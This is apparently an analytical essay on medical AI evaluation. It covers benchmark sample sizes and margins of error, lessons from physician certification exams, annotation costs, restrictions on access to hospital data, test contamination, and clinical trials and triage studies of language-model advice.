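PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints across 100 tasks, an average of 6.7 per task. If a model passed 80% of them and the checkpoints were independent, the margin of error would be 3 points. If checkpoints within the same task had a correlation of 0.3, the 670 would be equivalent to about 247 independent ones, and the margin would be 5 points. If each task's checkpoints always passed or failed together, they would be equivalent to only 100, and the margin would be 8 points.

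A benchmark can have many questions but few patients. WARD's 240 decision points come from 40 people. ClinEnv, by Lu and colleagues, has 26,043 decisions from 1,809 patients, or about 14 per patient. The problem is much smaller in ER-Reason's full set, where 3,984 visits come from 3,437 patients. A simple remedy is to calculate the confidence interval with the patient, rather than the question, as the unit.

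A hospital's patients also share its doctors, equipment and record-keeping habits. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from hospital to hospital with a standard deviation of 5 points. A score from one hospital could then be 10 points away from the average over all hospitals, even if the benchmark included every patient the hospital ever treated. ER-Reason's margin of 1.5 points applies only to visits like those in its one emergency department.

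### What medical examiners learned from simulated patients

Medical examiners had to choose between a few long cases and many short questions well before language models existed. In the 1960s they began using patient management problems, written simulations in which a candidate works through one patient's care. Norcini, Swanson and colleagues (1985), in *Reliability, validity and efficiency of multiple choice question and patient management problem*, studied the use of these problems in the American Board of Internal Medicine's certifying exams of 1980 to 1982, which 7,000 to 8,000 doctors took each year.

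Each case in these exams began with the patient's history and examination, followed by three to six problems with 30 to 60 options in all. Most problems were about which tests to order and how to treat the patient, and later problems often introduced a complication. A committee weighted every option, typically from +10 for an essential step to −12 for a dangerous one, and a candidate's score was the sum of the weights of the options they chose.

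The simulations looked more like medical practice than multiple-choice questions did, and many examiners believed they tested problem-solving as well as knowledge. However, a doctor who did well on one case often did badly on the next, a pattern researchers call case specificity. Norcini and colleagues' figures imply an average correlation of only 0.14 to 0.18 between doctors' scores on any two cases.

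This makes an exam with few cases unreliable. Reliability is the degree to which candidates would get similar results on another version of the test. It runs from 0 to 1, and examiners often treat 0.8 as the minimum. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected estimates for several kinds of exam.

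| Kind of exam | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Patient management problems | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Short stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short assessments with real patients | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The article lists 0.93 for both four and eight hours of multiple choice. The four-hour figure must be a mistake. The formula gives 0.87, as do the slides of a talk by van der Vleuten (2018). Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading the comparison too strictly, because each row is based on a single study and the studies had different designs.

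By these figures, patient management problems need eight hours to reach the reliability that multiple choice reaches in just under three. The reason, according to Norcini and colleagues, is that in an hour a candidate could answer 30 multiple-choice questions but finish only two or three patient problems. Each problem took as long as 11 questions, but the exam results imply that it added only as much reliability as three to five. In 1980, adding six hours of patient problems to 7.4 hours of multiple choice barely changed the exam's reliability, which was 0.92 for multiple choice alone and 0.91 for the whole exam.

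Norcini and colleagues counted each patient problem as one independent item, however many choices it contained, because the exam sampled cases and not choices within a case. In some multiple-choice formats, they counted questions separately even when several shared an introduction, which may have overstated the reliability of those formats. But ordinary questions with one best answer don't have this problem, and their reliability over four hours was still 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for patient problems.

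The evidence mostly suggested that the simulations didn't make up for their lower reliability by measuring something the questions missed. After correction for unreliability, the correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.86 to 0.93. The exam scores explained only 12 to 15% of the variation in supervisors' ratings of the doctors, and the simulations alone accounted for 3 to 13% of that explained variation. However, supervisors' ratings are an imperfect measure of skill, and Norcini and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations may have tested something the ratings didn't pick up.

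Examiners moved towards short vignettes that each test one important decision, the format that MedQA imitates. Medical schools kept some realism through the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), introduced in the 1970s, in which candidates rotate through short stations, often with an actor playing the patient. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that standardisation contributes less to an OSCE's reliability than the number of patients and examiners each candidate meets. The table supports this, since short assessments with real patients have high reliability despite being among the least standardised methods listed. Long cases make a test unreliable because there is time for only a few of them, not because they are realistic.

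*Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* reports that most reliability estimates for OSCEs fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and that the exams usually need at least four hours. One exam for surgeons exceeded a reliability of 0.8 in three hours by using 38 stations, which left only four and a half minutes for each. *Assessment formats in dental medicine*, a review of exams for dentists, lists costs of €86 to €181 per candidate.

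Examiners also tried simulations much like today's interactive benchmarks. *An evaluation of a computer simulation in the assessment of physician competence* (Norcini, Meskauskas and colleagues, 1986) tested one in which doctors typed questions in ordinary language to a computer-simulated patient. The simulation was as valid as multiple-choice questions and patient management problems, but less reliable than either for the time it took. The National Board of Medical Examiners ran large trials of another simulation in 1989 and 1990. According to *Scoring Computerized Patient Simulations*, the program matched typed requests against 3,000 possible actions and gave partial credit for timing and sequence. The USMLE later included computer-delivered cases alongside its multiple-choice questions.

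These results carry over to language models only in part. Testing time matters less, because a model doesn't tire and can take many cases at once, though each case costs money to write and check. Reliability also depends on how much the candidates differ. Doctors who sit a specialist exam have had similar training, whereas the 12 models on PhysicianBench scored between 5% and 46%. A hundred tasks are enough to separate the best of them from the worst, but not models of similar ability. As with exam scores, the close match between the two formats in doctors may not hold for models.

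### Physicians' time and computing

Wang and colleagues report the cost of checking cases in unusual detail. Physicians spent 1,772 hours reviewing cases for LiveClin at about $24 an hour, for a total of $42,304. They approved 1,822 cases, an average of just under an hour and about $23 per approved case. The team then left out 415 of these to balance the disease groups. At an assumed $150 an hour, the same work would have cost about $266,000.

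PhysicianBench needed less time in total because it is small. A review took about 20 minutes and most tasks went through at least two rounds, which comes to at least 67 hours for 100 tasks. That figure excludes the time spent turning 185 candidate consultations into tasks and the time specialists spent on their original replies, which the hospital had already paid for. Eight of the 11 reviewers were internists with no other listed specialty, although the tasks cover 21 specialties. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable because the reviewers only had to check that each task faithfully reflected the specialist's reply.

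ER-Reason shows how the cost of physician annotation limits the number of cases. Mehandru and colleagues could use nearly 4,000 visits to test the final diagnosis, because the hospital record supplies the reference answer. The 194 stepwise cases needed 2,555 annotations by emergency physicians, about 13 per case.

Running a workflow benchmark also takes far more computing than running an exam. MedQA's US test requires 1,273 replies, most of which can be short. GPT-5.4 averaged nine turns per stage of ClinEnv, so one pass through its 9,297 stages takes about 84,000 turns. The simulated sources and part of the grading require further model calls.

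Long tasks are especially expensive because an agent usually rereads the whole history of the task at each turn. PhysicianBench works this way, and GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task. If it makes one call per turn, it reads the first result about 42 times, and the total text it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Providers can reduce the cost by storing text the model has already processed, but a team with a fixed budget must still choose between more cases, more runs of each case and more models.

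### Access to hospital records

Records from real patients raise privacy problems that exam questions don't. The MIMIC-IV database is free, but researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects, obtain approval as credentialed users and sign a data use agreement, according to the instructions for MIMIC. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the database, tells researchers in its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) to treat datasets made from it as sensitive and to share them under the original agreement. Anyone who wants the 2,400 cases that Hager and colleagues prepared must go through the same steps.

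Access to datasets can be slow or impossible. PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) warned in June 2026 of significant delays in approving new users because of staffing changes. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked some datasets for users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries to comply with American rules on sensitive data. Researchers there may be unable to repeat published tests that use those datasets.

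The rules also affect which models researchers can test. Because of the MIMIC terms, Hager and colleagues tested only open models in 2024. But PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) had already allowed researchers to use GPT models through Microsoft's Azure if they opted out of human review. It prohibited sending the data to ChatGPT or OpenAI's own service.

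PhysioNet's current rule, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), still forbids sharing the data with third parties and strongly recommends running models locally. It allows cloud services that keep no data, don't train on it and let no human review it, but researchers must verify this themselves and must not use a service if they can't. Lu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on ClinEnv under such an arrangement, so the terms no longer exclude commercial models. The rule dates from 24 September 2025, and PhysioNet had announced no newer one by late November 2026.

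A hospital may set stricter limits on which models can process its own records. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, a study from October 2026, privacy requirements ruled out proprietary models, so it is unknown how proprietary models would have compared with the open ones.

PhysicianBench altered its patient records before releasing them, so anyone can download its tasks, records and graders without these restrictions. However, the records are less realistic than those available only under an agreement.

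### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or their answers during training. The model can then repeat an answer it couldn't work out. Suppose a model would get 80% of unseen questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test. It scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 85%. If a rival model hasn't seen the test, comparing their scores is unfair, and adding more contaminated questions doesn't fix that.

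Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, which includes MedQA, so a model may have been trained on the questions used to test it. The problem remains when an old question is made interactive. According to Lu and colleagues, AgentClinic takes its cases from MedQA and from picture quizzes in a medical journal. A model that has memorised the original question might match the patient to it after a few replies. PhysicianBench's files are also public, so future models could be trained on them.

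Restricted access keeps a benchmark off the open web, and a ban on data retention stops test cases from reaching a developer when its model is tested. These measures give a hospital-record benchmark some protection that an exam benchmark lacks. But the protection depends on thousands of users following the agreement, and PhysioNet says it can't verify what outside services do with the data.

LiveClin's half-yearly renewal also offers protection, but it can be short-lived. The first edition came out in February 2026 with reports from the first half of 2025, so those reports could already have been in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025.

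Each edition is also a new sample of cases. With 1,407 cases and a score of 35.7%, LiveClin's margin of error is 2.5 points, and the margin for the difference between two such editions is about 3.5. A model's score may therefore fall by 3 points just because the new cases are harder. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing old and new models on the same edition. Paying physicians to check two editions a year would cost about $85,000 at LiveClin's rates.

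### Realism, label quality and scale

The table compares the main benchmarks. The margin is for a score of 50%, where it is widest, and treats the cases as independent.

| Benchmark | Source | Test cases (margin in points) | Stages | Reference answer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US part | Study websites | 1,273 (2.7) | One question | Answer key | Public |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams | 6,150 (1.2) | One question | Answer key | Public |
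| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 500 (4.4) | One question | Two annotators | Public |
| LiveClin | Published case reports | 1,407 (2.6) | 3 to 6 questions | Case report, checked by physicians | Public |
| MIMIC-CDM | Boston hospital records | 2,400 (2.0) | Requests for tests, then diagnosis and treatment | Recorded diagnosis | Credentialed |
| ClinEnv | Boston hospital records | 3,509 (1.7) | 2.65 on average | Recorded decisions, located by a language model | Credentialed |
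| ER-Reason, decisions | Records of one emergency department | 3,984 (1.6) | Three separate decisions | Recorded decisions | Credentialed |
| ER-Reason, stepwise | Records of the same department | 194 (7.0) | 3 to 5 findings | Three emergency physicians | Credentialed |
| MedAgentBench | Stanford patient profiles | 300 (5.7) | Mostly one action | Tasks written by physicians | Public |
| PhysicianBench | Altered Stanford consultations | 100 (9.8) | 6.7 checkpoints on average | Specialist's reply, checked by physicians | Public |

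MedAgentBench's margin of error is probably wider than the table shows, because its 300 tasks come from ten templates. ClinEnv's may be narrower, because scores usually vary less with partial credit than with right-or-wrong marking.

Researchers have built benchmarks that combine any two of realism, label quality and scale, but not all three. LiveClin has more than a thousand physician-checked cases, but they are published accounts of mostly rare diseases. ClinEnv and the decision tasks in ER-Reason use thousands of real hospital visits, but nobody has checked whether the recorded decisions were right. PhysicianBench and ER-Reason's stepwise cases start from real patients and use physicians' judgements, but they are too small to distinguish models that perform similarly.

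No benchmark in the table combines all three. The cost of physicians' time doesn't fully explain this. At an assumed three minutes per annotation, a thousand stepwise cases with 13 annotations each would take 650 hours, little more than a third of the time LiveClin's reviewers spent. Emergency physicians cost more than $24 an hour, and someone would also have to select and prepare the cases, but a large laboratory or a public funder could afford the work.

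Every benchmark in the table that uses patient records takes them from one hospital or hospital system. Getting records from several hospitals may be harder, because each has its own privacy rules, software and ways of writing notes.

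## Whether workflow scores carry over to practice

Even a workflow benchmark that uses real records from many hospitals and has reliable reference answers could still test only the model by itself. In practice, a doctor decides whether to follow the model's advice, or a patient decides what to tell it and what to do afterwards. MedQA scores correlate moderately with results on other clinical tasks, but most of those tasks are tests too. Workflow scores may likewise predict other test results without predicting better care.

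### Written cases and real emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. Five used curated cases and the sixth used records from a Boston emergency department.

In the first experiment, o1-preview, an early version of o1, attempted 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Some of these cases may have been in its training data, but its accuracy was not significantly lower on cases published after that data ended (73.5%) than on earlier ones (79.8%).

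Three of the curated experiments reused cases that doctors and GPT-4 had answered in earlier studies. The first row of the table gives the share of answers with full marks, and the other rows give median scores.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up clinical reasoning | 20 | 98% | 59% | 35% |
| Managing a patient's care | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

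In the remaining experiment, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4.

The emergency experiment used 76 randomly selected patients. The o1 model and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses from what the record contained at three points in each visit. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them, and could rarely tell. The table shows how often the model's lists and each physician's lists earned credit for an exact or very close diagnosis.

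| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician, but by admission its lead had shrunk to two. Every patient seems to have reached the admission stage, so the experiment probably left out people who went home. It therefore can't show whether o1 would suspect serious disease too often in patients with minor complaints.

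Brodeur and colleagues call this experiment a proof of concept, because emergency decisions are often about triage, disposition and immediate treatment rather than the exact diagnosis. The surgeon Ewen Harrison similarly says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the paper doesn't analyse which patients the model misdiagnosed. Its errors could be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

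### Credit for long lists

A grading scheme can favour a model that lists more possibilities. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of an eLetter to *Science*, allenlimd argues that this inflated o1-preview's scores. The scale for grading lists of diagnoses gives full marks if the correct one appears anywhere in the list, and the instructions set no limit on length. On 101 cases, o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time but had it in its top ten 81.2% of the time.

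Scoring in the management cases is mostly based on points for each correct item, with no deductions for unnecessary ones. In a question about unexplained weight loss, an abdominal CT scan and asking whether the patient has enough to eat each earn one point. The scoring of test plans for the journal's cases had a similar weakness. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

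The objection about long lists is convincing for the management cases, where the 55-point lead over doctors probably overstates the difference in judgement. But long lists can't explain all of the results. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview also beat doctors on the 101 cases when only the first diagnosis counted. In the six diagnostic reasoning cases, an answer consists of three diagnoses and up to three next steps, so listing more would gain little. The model's estimated lead there was 20 points, with a confidence interval from about zero to 41. Because the lead wasn't statistically significant, allenlimd describes it as small or absent, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was large or absent.

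In the emergency experiment, a correct diagnosis further down the list could earn the same credit as one listed first, though the eLetter describes the results as the share of patients for whom o1 put the right diagnosis first. The eLetter's objection may therefore apply to this experiment too, if o1's lists were longer than the physicians'. Grading only the first diagnosis would settle whether it does.

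Long lists of tests also cost money. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study of 200 cases in which the tests and referrals recommended by models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. If a grading scheme never deducts points for unnecessary tests, its scores won't reflect this extra cost.

### Doctors with access to GPT-4

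The six diagnostic cases come from an earlier randomised trial. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through them (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated benefit of giving doctors GPT-4 was 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8).

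If the model's ability had carried over fully, the doctors who used it would have scored close to 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, points out that the trial didn't test why they fell short. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The researchers had also refined their own prompt before testing GPT-4 alone.

The second trial, described in the preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 doctors on the five management cases that o1-preview later answered. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), doctors scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a benefit of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), with doctors taking about two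 minutes longer per case. Some of the gain may reflect longer answers, because the trial used the grading scheme that allenlimd criticises.

Doctors using GPT-4 thus matched the model alone in one trial and scored far below it in the other. The model's score was a poor predictor of how much it would help them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and neither trial involved patients.

### Trials in working clinics

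Later trials put language models into routine care, where researchers can measure what happens to patients, but they don't always do so. In *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review of several kinds of AI tools, only five of 11 studies reported patient-level results.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of GPT-4o that enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, typed their notes into the record system as usual. For a random half of the 103 officers, the model received these notes and returned advice and a green, yellow or red signal.

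The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the model and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

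The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the model and 401 to the group without it, while another contributed 90 and 585, respectively. The adjusted estimate is therefore the better guide. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

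Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the model. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. Workflow benchmarks score much the same things, so this trial shows that improving them need not detectably improve patients' health. The ratings may exaggerate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes.

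*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier study of the same kind of tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, shows why a benchmark that scores only agreement with guidelines could miss harmful advice. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them. But 115 records (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In another 118 records, the officer's first notes contained a risk that was gone from the final version.

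Trials can also show benefits that have little to do with diagnosis. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot that took a history and wrote a referral report. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes after patients had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes without it, and patients found communication easier. They had also spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so only the specialists saved time. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports much more useful than the control reports, which contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial didn't measure whether patients' health improved.

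Google has also begun to test a chatbot on real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation. None met the criteria for a safety stop, but the physicians stepped in with corrections or additions in up to six. With none in 98 conversations, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The study took place at one hospital, Google's parent company funded it, and it had no comparison group.

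### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Patients can also consult a model without a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and gender. Using only the message and without asking questions, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. In 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the reference answer.

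That figure comes from only four of the 60 cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In each pair, one case includes measurements and the other only symptoms and history. Of the 64 replies, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those were about asthma.

In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski recounts the reply from a member of OpenAI's health team, who made the same point about asthma. OpenAI had also rerun the test and let the model respond naturally, and in over 80% of the worrying cases the model asked for more information.

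*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how format affects models' answers. In the first, five models answered 17 new cases and were right 63.6% of the time under the original rules and 70.1% with ordinary patient messages and free-text replies. The difference was much larger for three of the models on an asthma case. They picked emergency care in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but recommended it every time when they answered in their own words. The other two models recommended it every time in both formats.

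The second study used one version of each of the original 60 cases. Six models answered them in four formats, and two LLM judges converted the free-text replies into answer letters.

| Message | Reply | Right, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording and rules | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, rules removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
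| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free replies did worse. An earlier version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues had claimed that natural conversation restores the models' performance, and they withdrew that claim. Every under-triaged free reply advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day, and many gave conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or couldn't be checked. The judges had to score only the main recommendation, so many of these replies counted as errors. A clinician reviewed two replies to the symptom-only emergencies and considered them appropriate and safe.

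The results show that the format can triple the measured rate of under-triage, but they don't rule out that ChatGPT Health under-triages emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models, not ChatGPT Health, and used only one of the 16 versions of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency in four. Two diagnoses are too few to make either 17% or 50% a reliable estimate for emergencies in general. The paper proposes a test in which the model can ask questions and receives scripted answers, which would show what it recommends once it has the missing facts.

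### Members of the public and the models' advice

A reply that tells people to measure their ketones is safe only if they do so and act on the result. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people use such advice. In this trial, which Raman and colleagues reanalysed, 1,298 adults in Britain read medical scenarios and said which condition might be responsible and what they should do. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

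When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models still identified the condition in 64% of the conversations, so about half of the loss occurred because people overlooked the correct answer or chose another suggestion. A benchmark that grades only the model's reply doesn't measure this half.

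Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with simulated patients, as many interactive benchmarks do. Neither these simulations nor exam questions predicted the problems that real people had. This is direct evidence against using simulated patients in workflow benchmarks, but it covers only three models from 2024. The human participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might read the replies more carefully.

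### Proposals for the next tests

In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues (2026) want benchmarks to assess reasoning, process safety and resource use as well as the final output. Such scoring could penalise a model that proposes 30 tests or a harmful step, even if it reaches the correct diagnosis. It might also change which models look best. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, which tested 31 models on 100 real consultations. Scores for avoiding harm correlated only moderately with scores on existing benchmarks.

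*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* proposes a protocol that adds a layer of testing between fixed questions and studies in clinics. In this layer, the model works through short simulated episodes with an interruption or a new fact, such as a patient's message about worsening breathlessness after a change of drug. The protocol would require researchers to say which layer a result comes from and bar them from presenting it as evidence of clinical benefit.

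The protocol scores the decision to pass a case to a human by weighing two kinds of error. If correct decisions earn nothing, the score is

−(*c*₁ × missed cases + *c*₂ × unnecessary referrals)

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of each error. Suppose that ten of 100 messages need a human. Model A misses one of them and refers 20 others unnecessarily, while model B misses three and refers four unnecessarily. If a missed case costs ten times as much as an unnecessary referral, A scores −30 and B scores −34. If it costs five times as much, A scores −25 and B scores −19, so B wins. The protocol therefore requires researchers to set the costs before the test.

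Other researchers put trials first. Brodeur and colleagues call urgently for trials, and the computer scientist Aldo Faisal told the Science Media Centre that models should give second opinions at triage only after trials show a real benefit. This is the right standard for claims about patients' health, but trials are too slow to compare every new model. Newer models had overtaken GPT-4o by the time the Kenyan results came out in June 2026. Researchers will still have to use benchmarks to choose which models are worth a trial, so it matters whether benchmark scores are a good guide to that choice.

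### Evidence that a benchmark predicts outcomes

To test directly whether workflow scores carry over to practice, researchers would randomly assign clinicians or clinics to use one of several models with clearly different scores on the same workflow benchmark. If the benchmark predicts outcomes, patients should do better where the higher-scoring models are in use. A trial comparing one model with no model can't show this, however large it is.

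None of the trials in working clinics made such a comparison. Tao and colleagues came close. They compared two versions of their chatbot in a simulation but then gave patients only the version that did better, so nobody knows whether the other would have done worse in the hospitals.

The main obstacle is the number of patients a trial would need. Suppose treatment fails in 2.0% of patients with one model and 1.8% with a better one. A trial would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 220,000 with the allowance Agweyu and colleagues made for patients who share a clinician. A trial that measured more frequent events, such as unnecessary tests or harmful advice that reaches the notes, would need far fewer patients, but researchers would then have to show that these events affect patients' health.

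Existing data could provide a cheaper first check. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the anonymised notes, GPT-4o's advice and the patients' outcomes within a year of publication. Researchers could grade the advice using a workflow benchmark's method and see whether patients whose officers received better advice had fewer treatment failures. They would have to allow for how ill each patient was, since difficult cases may lead to both worse advice and worse outcomes. With only 102 failures in the GPT-4o group, the analysis could detect a strong relationship but would probably miss a weak one.
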